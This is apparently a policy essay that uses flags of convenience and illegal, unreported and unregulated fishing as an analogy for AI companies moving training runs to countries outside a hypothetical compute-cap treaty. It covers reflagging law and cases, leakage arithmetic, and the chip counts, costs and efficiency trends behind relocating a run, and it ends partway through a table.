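# Flags of Convenience and Illegal Fishing as an Analogy for Moving AI Training Offshore

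## What flags, illegal fishing and offshore AI training have in common

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which a ship's owner has little connection beyond the registration. A ship on the high seas is subject to the law of the country where it is registered. Many countries register foreign-owned ships, so an owner who dislikes one country's rules can often re-register the ship in another. For decades, fishing firms have avoided treaty catch limits by flying the flag of a country that never joined the treaty. Governments have responded with port inspections, blacklists, trade conditions and rules aimed at the owners.

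Companies that train large AI models may one day be able to make a similar move. If a group of governments agreed to limit the computation used to train a single model, a company could build or rent a data centre in a country outside the agreement and train its model there. The drafters of such an agreement will want to know whether the remedies that governments tried at sea would work against that company.

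### Leaving a rule without breaking it

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party (a state that has not joined it) unless that state consents. Lawyers call this the *pacta tertiis* rule.

Under Article 38, however, a treaty rule can come to bind states that have not joined the treaty if it becomes customary law, which arises from what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom usually forms slowly, and states tend to dispute whether it has formed. Urrutia (2018), in *Combating Unregulated Fishing Through Unilateral Trade Measures*, argues that American and European trade measures against non-party fishing count as practice towards such a custom, but he leaves open whether the custom exists yet.

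Treaties bind states and affect firms mostly through national law. A trawler company in a member state keeps to a catch limit because its government has made the limit a licence condition. If the company reflags the trawler to a state outside the treaty, that condition no longer applies. Unless the company's home state also regulates what its nationals do abroad, the company can then exceed the limit without breaking any rule, and the new flag state violates no obligation because it never joined the treaty. If members cut their combined catch by 40,000 tonnes and reflagged boats take 10,000 tonnes of what the members gave up, a quarter of the intended reduction is lost, which is usually called leakage.

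### Flag states, open registries and fisheries bodies

A ship's flag state, the state that registers it, has nearly exclusive authority over it on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. These waters cover about 45 percent of the planet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Illegal, Unreported, and Unregulated (IUU) Fishing* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress. Urrutia traces the whole problem to the flag state's authority combined with an even older rule, the freedom of every state's ships to fish the high seas.

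Reflagging means moving a ship's registration from one state to another. An open registry is a ship register that accepts foreign owners. Critics call an open registry a "flag of convenience" when it has low fees and light rules. Running one is not in itself illegal. In a paper published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), Doulman insists that countries with open registries have the same duty as any other to authorise their fishing vessels properly and to control them. Critics complain that many flag-of-convenience states lack the capacity or the will to do so.

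Regional fisheries bodies, which are treaty organisations that manage a stock or a sea area, set catch limits on the high seas. Urrutia counts roughly 17 with the power to adopt binding measures, which apply only to their members. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges fishing nations to cooperate in managing high-seas stocks, but not through any particular body, so a state can stay outside the relevant one without an obvious breach. Under the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a state must join the regional body where its vessels fish, apply that body's measures, or keep its vessels out. The agreement had 89 parties by 2018, when Urrutia wrote, but it binds only those parties, so other states can still stay outside the regional bodies as they could under the 1982 convention.

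The gap is narrower than the size of the high seas suggests. The Congressional Research Service notes that about 95 percent of the world's marine catch comes from exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore that coastal states control. A foreign flag gives a vessel no right to fish there. Reflagging to a non-party helps mainly with stocks that live in or pass through the high seas, though some of these, such as Antarctic toothfish, are valuable.

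### What "illegal, unreported and unregulated" means

Officials call all of this illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing, though the three terms cover different conduct. The standard definitions come from FAO's *International Plan of Action* (2001), a voluntary document that FAO's fisheries committee approved by consensus.

Fishing is *illegal* when a vessel fishes in a state's waters without permission or against that state's laws. It is also illegal when a vessel breaks rules that bind its flag state as a member of a regional fisheries body, or violates other national laws or international obligations.

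*Unreported* fishing is fishing that the crew or firm misreports or fails to report when a national authority or regional body requires a report.

Fishing is *unregulated* in two cases. In the first, a vessel that has no nationality, or flies the flag of a state that isn't party to a regional body, fishes in that body's area in a way that conflicts with its measures. In the second, no measures exist for the area or stock, and the fishing is inconsistent with a state's general responsibility to conserve marine life.

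A short paragraph after these definitions acknowledges that some unregulated fishing may be "not in violation of applicable international law". The label "IUU" therefore covers both vessels that break rules binding on them and vessels that may have complied with every rule that binds their flag state. Some lawyers object to this. Urrutia cites Andrew Serdy, who called the concept an illegitimate short cut to a legitimate goal. American law distinguishes the two cases. In the definition that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, parties to a fisheries agreement commit IUU fishing when they "violate" its measures, and non-parties do so when they "undermine" the conservation of the fish.

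Non-party fishing is still harmful because it removes fish from the stock just as poaching does, and FAO's *Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated (IUU) fishing* adds that IUU fishing as a whole puts honest fishers at a disadvantage. But a government that wants to stop a non-party vessel cannot accuse its flag state of breaking the treaty. It needs another basis for acting, such as control over its own ports or market.

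### Training runs and compute caps

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model performs well. The size of a run is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

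where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. A compute cap is a limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model.

The most detailed picture of such a cap is a draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership with these limits:

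| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The upper threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both would have exceeded it. They describe their thresholds as best guesses that negotiators could change.

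FLOP can't be observed from outside a building, so the draft also regulates chips. It bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two and a half weeks but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A group that stays under the chip limit could therefore evade the approval requirement, but would struggle to carry out a prohibited run at a useful speed.

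The draft estimates that a halt by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. It would therefore deny advanced chips to non-parties.

No treaty caps AI training as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and diplomacy the following autumn did not move toward it. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Singapore's foreign minister wanted new institutions to set safeguards and standards but thought it too late to ask for a pause. Days earlier, President Trump had told the same UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders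 call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026).

The two leading AI powers have reached some smaller agreements. In September, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In November, the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to the US treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns the use of AI in war and does not cover training. Later that month, the UN secretary-general was still asking for basic safeguards, according to the headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). A company escaping a compute cap is therefore hypothetical for now, while fishing vessels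 have a long record of evading rules at sea.

### How the parts correspond

| Role | Fishing | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that does the work | Ship | Data centre |
| State whose law governs the equipment | Flag state | Host state, on whose territory the data centre stands |
| Limit | Catch limit of a regional fisheries body | Compute cap (none in force) |
| Way out | Reflagging to a non-party | Building or renting a data centre in a non-party |
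| Product | Catch | Trained model |
| Checkpoint | Port | Uncertain; perhaps the supply of chips, or the firms that rent out computing power |
| Source of income | Fish market | Market for AI products and services |
| Party that profits | The vessel's real owner, often behind a shell company | The company that orders the training run |

Some rows match better than others. A flag is a legal status that travels with the ship, and an owner can change it while the ship is at sea. But a host state has authority over a data center because the building is on its territory, so a company that wants a new host state has to find or build machines there.

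The analogy is weakest in the checkpoint row. A fishing vessel has to bring its catch ashore somewhere, or hand it to another ship that will, and a port official can inspect the hold. A finished model is a set of files that a company can send abroad over the internet. If AI has a similar checkpoint, it may well come before training, when a company obtains its chips.

### Three kinds of exit

A firm that wants to escape a limit can move to a country that has not joined the agreement, move to a member country that does not enforce the limit, or hide what it does. The remedies differ because the law fails at a different point in each case.

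An activity can move to a state that is not party to an agreement without anyone breaking a promise. Unregulated fishing in its simplest form works this way. Urrutia gives the example of six vessels that fished for toothfish in Antarctic waters for more than a decade under the flags of states outside the commission that manages the fishery. One of them, the *Asian Warrior*, flew at least nine flags between 2003 and 2018, including those of Equatorial Guinea, Sierra Leone and North Korea.

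When the new flag state is a party that does not enforce the limit, the limit still binds it, and a vessel that exceeds the limit is fishing illegally. Other members can hold that state to its commitment. The AI draft would work the same way. Each party would have to prohibit and prevent forbidden development within its borders and jurisdiction, so a host state that ignored such development would be in breach, and the other parties could use the agreement's dispute process against it. They would have no such claim against a non-party.

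Falsifying a fishing logbook and failing to declare a data centre are both forms of concealment. Scher and colleagues treat covert state-backed projects inside the agreement as a separate threat from countries outside it. To find hidden projects, they would rely on chip supply chain tracking, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. They point out that methods for catching secret violations do not prevent open ones, against which they would use export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, stronger measures.

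The comparison with flags of convenience applies to the two open exits, moving to a non-party and moving to a party that does not enforce the rules. In both cases, other governments may know which ship is fishing, or which data centre is training a model, and still lack a lawful and effective way to stop it. Hidden training runs are mainly a detection problem, for which the history of ship registers is less useful. Real cases can combine open exit with concealment, however. The *Asian Warrior* changed its name 17 times in the same fifteen years, and a company that trained its models in a non-party could similarly use shell companies to hide who had ordered the run.

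## How ships change flag and fishing fleets escape catch limits

### Changing flag, step by step

Changing a ship's flag is mostly paperwork. Liberia has the world's largest ship registry by carrying capacity, and an American company, LISCR, runs it for the government. LISCR's *Transfer from Another Flag* (2024), a checklist for shipowners, sets out the steps.

1. The owner acquires a legal presence in Liberia, either by forming a Liberian company to hold the ship or by registering a foreign company there. The checklist does not ask for an office or staff in the country.
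2. The owner files an application and proves ownership with a bill of sale. If the ship is keeping its owner, a certificate from the old registry will do.
3. The owner shows that the ship is fit to sail. This takes a statement from a classification society (a private body that surveys ships), papers on crewing, safety and security, and, for larger ships, insurance against oil spills and wreck removal. Ships aged 20 or more, and those with a poor record in port inspections, also need an inspection before they can join.
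4. The owner pays the fee.
5. The old registry deletes the ship and certifies that it has done so. If that certificate isn't ready, Liberia will register the ship anyway, provided the owner supplies an extract from the old register and promises to send the certificate within 30 days.

LISCR's *Vessel Registration* page advertises same-day responses, filing by email and "instant registration". Preparation takes longer, and the checklist recommends allowing at least three working days to collect company documents from abroad. Owners first receive a provisional certificate, which in Liberia has the same legal status as a permanent one. In the Marshall Islands, the provisional certificate lasts 12 months, and the first safety inspection can come up to 60 days after registration, according to the Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *Vessel Registration and Instrument Recording*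 (2023).

Registration fees vary with the size of the ship. Some flags have cost fishing vessels only a few hundred dollars, according to *The Changing Nature of High Seas Fishing* (Gianni and Simpson, 2005), a report funded by the Australian government, a union federation and WWF. Leaving a register can cost even less. Singapore charges S$14 for a deletion certificate and asks the owner to name the next registry and give a reason (Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore, *Closure of Registry*).

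Once the new registration takes effect, the new flag state's law governs the ship on the high seas, and any fishing licence that depended on the old flag lapses. Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids a ship to change flag during a voyage, except in a real change of registry. The article also rules out sailing under two flags and using whichever is convenient, and other states may treat a ship that does this as having no nationality. Owners still try it. *Off the Hook* (2020), a report by the Environmental Justice Foundation, a British charity, describes how the trawler *Mahawa* was operating under the flags of both Guinea and Sierra Leone. The two governments discovered this only when they compared records.

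A ship can also change flag while its flag state is prosecuting it. In April 2017 the *Wisdom Sea Reefer*, a refrigerated fish carrier under the Honduran flag, took part in a transfer of fish at sea that broke Indian Ocean tuna rules. Honduras opened proceedings, but before they ended the ship had obtained Bolivian nationality under a new name. Honduras fined it $50,000 in February 2018 and refused to issue a deletion certificate until the owner paid. The ship still later flew the flags of Moldova and Cameroon. Thai authorities arrested it in September 2019, and the fine was still unpaid two months later, according to the Environmental Justice Foundation.

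Some registries would have turned that ship away. Singapore requires proof that the old registration has ended and rejects any vessel that another registry has struck off for breaking mandatory rules, according to the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Permanent Registration* page. But each registry sets its own conditions, so an owner turned down by one can look for another that will accept the ship.

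### From Panama in the 1920s to today's registries

Shipowners used foreign flags to avoid rules long before anyone spoke of open registries. *Flags for sale* (Petrossian, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to the 16th century, when British vessels flew Spanish flags to get around restrictions on trade with the West Indies.

The modern use of flags of convenience began with American owners registering ships in Panama. During Prohibition in the 1920s, US-owned ships under the Panamanian flag could keep serving alcohol to passengers. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American owners used the same flag to supply European allies, because the Neutrality Act kept US-flagged ships out of the war zone. Both examples come from *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper by the British defence and security institute RUSI.

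After the Second World War, the ship registries of Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted foreign shipowners with low taxes and light rules. Trade unions objected that these registries undercut wages and safety, and a campaign by the International Transport Workers' Federation in the 1950s made "flag of convenience" a common term.

Open registries now hold most of the world's merchant fleet. The ten largest have 55 percent of its tonnage, and Liberia alone has 18 percent, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by ISL, a German shipping research institute. Greek owners control one of the largest fleets in the world, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts 58 percent of carrying capacity in five registries: Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Singapore and Hong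 Kong.

Foreign flags are much rarer in fishing. Petrossian and colleagues counted 1,222 fishing vessels with a foreign flag in 2018, about 5 percent of the roughly 25,000 in their database. The true share is probably higher, because foreign owners who use a local company to hide their ownership appear to be local. The Environmental Justice Foundation reports that 90 to 95 percent of Ghana's trawl fleet has some connection to Chinese interests, even though Ghana bars foreigners from owning trawlers.

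States earn little from flagging fishing vessels. An FAO-commissioned study examined 21 open registries in 2002 and found that fishing vessels brought in as little as 4.9 percent of the registries' gross revenue. Sierra Leone had about 50 fishing vessels on its open register and reported earning about $10,000 from them over four years, or about $50 per vessel per year. Gianni and Simpson estimated that the four leading flags of convenience in fishing together earned a few million dollars a year from a business that might be worth a billion dollars or more.

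An open registry could therefore give up foreign fishing vessels at little cost. The Marshall Islands has nearly done so. It considers a fishing vessel for registration only if a company resident in the islands operates it and the vessel regularly lands its catch in Marshall Islands waters or aboard processing vessels on the same register.

### The "genuine link" between ship and state

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets every state set its own conditions for granting its nationality to ships. It also requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship", but the convention does not define that link.

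The phrase "genuine link" goes back to a 1956 draft by the International Law Commission, the UN body that prepares treaties on general international law. The draft made a genuine link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. At the 1958 conference on the law of the sea, El Salvador objected that this infringed sovereignty, and the conference deleted the words about recognition. It kept the requirement for a genuine link, and the 1982 convention adopted the shortened version.

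Governments tried to supply a definition in the UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships of 1986. The treaty would have required a flag state to have a proper maritime administration and to give its nationals some part in either owning or crewing its ships. To take effect, it needed 40 member states with at least a quarter of world tonnage, and only about 15 states ever joined. Few governments had much reason to join. States with open registries would have put off their customers by joining, and many governments that disliked open registries had shipowners at home who used them. The legal committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, is now preparing guidelines on ship registration, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that they will not be mandatory.

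Because the link was not defined, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg had to interpret it. Its two main cases on the question both concern tankers that refuelled fishing vessels off West Africa.

In 1997 Guinea seized the *Saiga*, a ship flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship. The tribunal rejected this argument in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* in 1999. It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states grounds for challenging a registration. A state that believes a ship is escaping proper control can report the facts to the flag state under Article 94(6), and the flag state must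 then investigate.

*M/V Virginia G* arose from Guinea-Bissau's arrest of a Panamanian-flagged tanker. In its 2014 judgment, the tribunal confirmed that a state does not have to satisfy a genuine-link test before it grants its flag. Once it has granted the flag, the state must exercise effective control over the ship and ensure that the ship follows generally accepted international rules.

These judgments protect most merchant ships from having their nationality questioned in every port. They also mean that a government with a complaint about a badly run registry has to take it to the state that runs it.

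### Unable or unwilling

Many open registries are run well. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, publishes a yearly table that grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaties ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that in the latest edition, the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan.

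Such results weaken the oldest objection to open registries, that a small country cannot control ships whose owners live far away. Critics in the 1950s assumed that control required consulates, ports and a navy. A registry today can exercise much of that control with a few offices in shipping centres, private surveyors and the power to remove bad ships from its register. A recent argument in the law of the sea is therefore about whether a flag state is willing to control its ships, rather than whether it is able to.

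The argument rests on the purpose of a flag state's exclusive authority, which lets ships sail the high seas without interference and makes one state responsible for what each ship does. A state that knowingly shelters ships in breach of international rules benefits from this freedom without accepting the responsibility. On this view, other states may then stop recognising its exclusive authority over those ships and enforce the rules themselves.

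The *Saiga* judgment is the obvious obstacle to non-recognition. The proposed answer is that the tribunal ruled out challenges to a ship's registration, while non-recognition would leave the registration valid and deny only the flag state's right to keep others away. The drafting history gives this some support, since El Salvador's objection in 1958 was about conditions for granting nationality. But the tribunal also said that Guinea had no legal basis for refusing to recognise the *Saiga*'s right to its flag for want of a genuine link, which is hard to reconcile with such a narrow reading. Britain's 1826 order authorising the seizure of armed merchant ships under the Greek flag is also an awkward precedent, because it described the Greek authorities as willing but unable to stop the outrages.

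Proving unwillingness would also be difficult, and even under this argument, formal reports and high-level diplomacy should come before any boarding. The argument was made for sanctioned tankers and does not cover registries that are merely careless, which are the more familiar problem in fishing.

Still, the shift from ability to willingness explains how a registry can be strict about one kind of ship and indifferent to another, which the shipowners' table does not show. Liberia could evidently control ships, but it had not organised itself to control fishing vessels operating beyond its national waters. When the European Commission warned Liberia about illegal fishing, it found that the country's fisheries authorities had no information about these vessels. There were about 100 of them, mostly fish carriers, and the Environmental Justice Foundation adds that the maritime authority had not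 consulted the fisheries authorities before registering them.

### Toothfish, tuna and the *Viarsa 1*

Fishing firms used this system to catch Patagonian toothfish, for example. The fish is large, grows slowly and produces few young, and it sold for so much in the 1990s that crews called it "white gold", according to Ferrell's *Controlling flags of convenience*. A treaty body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), sets catch limits for its members across most of the fish's Antarctic range. A vessel under a non-member's flag could fish in the same waters without a quota.

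As governments put more pressure on those flags, some companies and vessels with a history of illegal toothfish fishing moved to the flags of CCAMLR members, Gianni and Simpson found. The catch limits then formally applied to them, but they gained a respectable flag and could hope that the new flag state would not check on them closely.

The best-known chase of the period involved a vessel flagged to Uruguay, a member of CCAMLR. In August 2003 an Australian patrol ship found the *Viarsa 1* near Heard Island, in Australia's part of the Southern Ocean, and suspected it of poaching toothfish. The vessel fled, and Australian and South African ships pursued it for more than 3,900 nautical miles before a boarding party took control in the South Atlantic.

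Australia could do this because the chase began inside its own exclusive economic zone. A coastal state may pursue a suspect vessel onto the high seas if the chase starts in waters where its rules apply and continues without interruption. If the patrol had met the *Viarsa 1* a few miles outside the zone, it would ordinarily have needed Uruguay's consent to board. The arrest succeeded, but a jury in Perth acquitted the crew members whom Australia prosecuted.

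In tuna fishing, controls on catches were weakest when fish were transferred at sea. Longliners, which catch tuna on lines many kilometres long, can stay out for months because tankers refuel them and refrigerated carriers collect their fish. A carrier that serves both licensed and unlicensed boats can mix their catches, which makes it hard for a buyer in Japan to tell them apart. Gianni and Simpson described this laundering of high-grade tuna as widespread in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. The carriers and tankers mostly operated legally, and almost no one regulated them.

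Some owners planned for a foreign flag from the start. Taiwanese yards built 51 fishing vessels over 24 metres long between 2001 and 2003, and by the end of 2003 all but one of them flew a flag of convenience. Many of the companies behind such vessels were based in Taiwan and the European Union, especially Spain. Landlocked Bolivia and Mongolia were among the countries selling flags.

Strict flag states can lose vessels this way. South Korea tightened control of its distant-water fleet after a warning from the European Commission in 2013. Four of its trawlers had apparently been fishing without valid licences off Puntland, in Somalia, and Korea stopped them from exporting their catch. They left the Korean register, changed their names and by early 2015 claimed to be Somali. In September 2019 the Environmental Justice Foundation documented another vessel of the same fleet fishing 0.3 nautical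 miles from the Puntland shore. Korea's fleet had improved without any better protection for the fish off Puntland.

Repeated flag changes also hide a vessel's past. Vessels on a combined list of known illegal fishers had changed flag more than three times on average, and over a quarter had used at least five flag states. These figures may somewhat overstate how often illegal fishing vessels change flag, because owners have a strong reason to change a vessel's identity once it is blacklisted.

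### What makes a flag attractive

Owners, unions and officials have offered many reasons why some flags attract foreign fishing vessels. Petrossian and colleagues tested 38 of these reasons. They used a commercial ship database to identify fishing vessels over 100 gross tonnes whose owner and flag belonged to different countries in 2013 and 2018. 115 countries had at least one such vessel. They measured a flag's desirability by its share of these vessels, and checked whether that share correlated with features such as treaty ratifications, taxes, corruption, port inspection records and fishing agreements.

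Foreign-flagged vessels were concentrated under relatively few flags but had begun to spread out. In 2013, 31 countries held 80 percent of them, and in 2018, 36 countries did. Honduras fell from 178 such vessels to 6 and Cambodia from 61 to none, a combined loss of 233. The world total fell by only 147, from 1,369 to 1,222, so other flags must have gained vessels. Petrossian and colleagues suggest that owners may have dispersed to new flags, and that EU trade sanctions probably explain Cambodia's losses. Their figures do not track individual vessels, so some of the missing boats may have been scrapped or changed owners.

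Eight of the 38 features had a statistically significant connection with desirability in 2013, and ten did in 2018. Popular flags tended to belong to countries with poor port inspection records and with EU warnings or sanctions over illegal fishing. These countries also scored somewhat lower on the UN's Human Development Index. In 2018, popular flags were also more likely to be offered on a website that sells registrations. Whether a country had ratified the main fisheries treaties made no measurable difference.

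Countries with more popular flags tended to belong to more regional fisheries bodies, with a rank correlation of 0.24 in 2013 and 0.28 in 2018, where 1 would be a perfect match. This result fits least well with the usual story, because owners who mainly wanted to escape treaties should have preferred states outside them. Countries with popular flags also had more agreements that gave their vessels access to other countries' waters. Many owners seem to have wanted a flag that came with fishing rights, which can be legal. Others may have wanted those rights together with weak supervision, as the toothfish companies did when they moved their vessels to the flags of CCAMLR members.

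These connections are weak and do not establish causes. The researchers tested each feature separately, without allowing for the size of a country's fishing industry, and accepted results with up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance. With 38 tests, about four would pass that threshold by chance alone. An EU warning may also be a response to a flag's popularity as much as a reason for it. The database could not identify owners behind local shell companies, who are likely to include some of the worst offenders. Poor port records and EU warnings appeared in the results for both years, which makes them more credible than features that appeared only once.

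### How much fish is at stake

Nobody knows how much fish IUU vessels take, and the best-known figures are old.

| Estimate | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion | Illegal and unreported catch worldwide, published in 2009 | Uses data that end in 2003 |
| About $1.2 billion a year | IUU fishing on the high seas, in a consultancy's report from around 2005 | Adds up separate estimates for tuna, toothfish, squid and other species |
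| $2 billion to $15 billion a year | Cost to developing countries, in a report from 2005 | The top of the range is more than seven times the bottom |
| Half of the toothfish in trade | IUU catch in the 1990s | Other estimates for the same fish are far higher |

The high-seas figure of $1.2 billion is the most relevant to escaping a treaty by reflagging, because in national waters the coastal state's rules apply whatever flag a vessel flies. Gianni and Simpson, who repeat the figure, call it a rough estimate. They explain that a better one was unavailable because FAO's catch statistics did not separate high-seas catches from those in national waters, and companies hid who owned the boats. The figure is 5 to 12 percent of the worldwide estimate, though the two were calculated differently. Reflagging to escape a treaty therefore probably accounts for a small part of all IUU fishing, even where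 it does great damage to a single stock.

Estimates for a single species can differ just as widely. Ferrell describes as conservative an estimate that half of the toothfish catch was illegal. He also cites the National Environmental Trust, an American campaign group, which estimated that poachers took five to six tonnes for every legal tonne, which would make the illegal share about 85 percent. Scientists at the time warned that illegal fishing could wipe out toothfish as a commercial species by 2007, but this did not happen. Campaigners and governments both had reasons to stress the danger, and poachers kept no honest records against which to check their claims.

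### Working out the leakage

The damage reflagging does to an agreement is easier to define than to measure. Suppose the members of a fisheries body catch 100,000 tonnes a year and agree to cut this to 60,000. Some owners respond by reflagging their boats in countries outside the agreement, and those boats take 25,000 tonnes from the same stock.

| | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
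| Members' catch | 100,000 tonnes | 60,000 tonnes |
| Reflagged boats' catch | 0 | 25,000 tonnes |
| Total | 100,000 tonnes | 85,000 tonnes |

Members have given up 40,000 tonnes, but the total has fallen by only 15,000. Leakage is the extra catch outside the treaty divided by the members' cut:

25,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.625, or 62.5 percent.

Leakage includes only the increase in catch by non-party boats. If those boats had already been taking 5,000 tonnes before the agreement, their catch would have grown by 20,000 tonnes, and leakage would be 50 percent. An analyst who overlooks the earlier catch will wrongly attribute it to the treaty.

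A catch limit can fail to protect a stock even if only some boats escape it. If the stock can replace 60,000 tonnes a year, and treaty members catch that much while boats outside the treaty catch another 25,000, the stock shrinks by 25,000 tonnes in the first year. Members could bring the total back to 60,000 only by cutting their own catch to 35,000, and each cut would give their remaining boats another reason to leave. If scarcity also raises the price of the fish, the boats outside the treaty earn more from each tonne.

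For a real fishery, the members' cut is usually on record. The 25,000 tonnes would have to be an estimate, because the owner of a boat that has changed flag to avoid a limit has little reason to report its catch.

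## What it takes to move an AI training run abroad

An owner can give a ship a new flag in a few days because only its papers change, but an AI company that wants a different law to govern its training run has to find enough chips abroad.

### How many chips a run needs

At the rate assumed earlier, 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second for each chip, a thousand H100s together perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would begin to prohibit training, therefore takes

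10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times larger and needs 100,000 chips to finish in the same 29 days. A company willing to wait could use 10,000 chips and finish in about nine and a half months.

| Size of the run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts |
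| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $310 million | 14 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts |

The prices are calculated from the 2025 figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips. The power column uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

Most recent leading models needed roughly the compute in the bottom row or less. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its record of pretraining progress in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said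 that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers begin at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

The disclosure worried people who had been counting on compute limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. The second point matters most for relocation, because a company would need a site with the power supply of a small city to train a dangerous model at 10^26 FLOP, but only an ordinary commercial data centre at 10^25.

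### Fewer chips every year

The number of chips that a given level of capability requires is also falling, because developers keep finding better training methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining many tests into one capability score, C, and relating it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b.

The number k measures how much capability, C, rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Ho and colleagues estimate k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297. By these estimates, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, each year.

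The estimate is shaky. It takes k from three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, and the uncertainty ranges from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold a year, and adds that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year.

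| Years from now | FLOP needed at sixfold a year | H100s for 29 days | H100s for 29 days at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 | 3,700 |

At the sixfold rate, it would take about two years and seven months before a developer could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models within a 10^24 FLOP cap. At the threefold rate, it would take a little over four years. Both rates come from a period in which companies could experiment freely, and progress might slow under a treaty that stopped large experiments. It might also speed up, as McCandlish expects, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. In either case, if negotiators never lowered the cap, developers could train more capable models under it each year, and the smallest site able to host a forbidden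 level of capability would keep shrinking.

### Building, renting and working through a subsidiary

A company can get chips abroad by building or renting a data centre. It can do either through a foreign subsidiary, which changes the name on the contract but not the machines' location.

| | Building | Renting remotely | Adding a subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The company buys and ships them | Already in place | No change |
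| Power | The company must secure a supply | The operator supplies it | No change |
| Staff | Builders and technicians on site | Engineers can stay at home | A director and an address |
| Data and weights | Sent by network or on drives | Sent by network or on drives | No change |
| Time | About a year for a large site, often longer | Days to months, if chips are free | Days to weeks |
| Cost of a 10^26 run | Over $3 billion for chips, plus the site | About $170 million | Company formation and legal fees |

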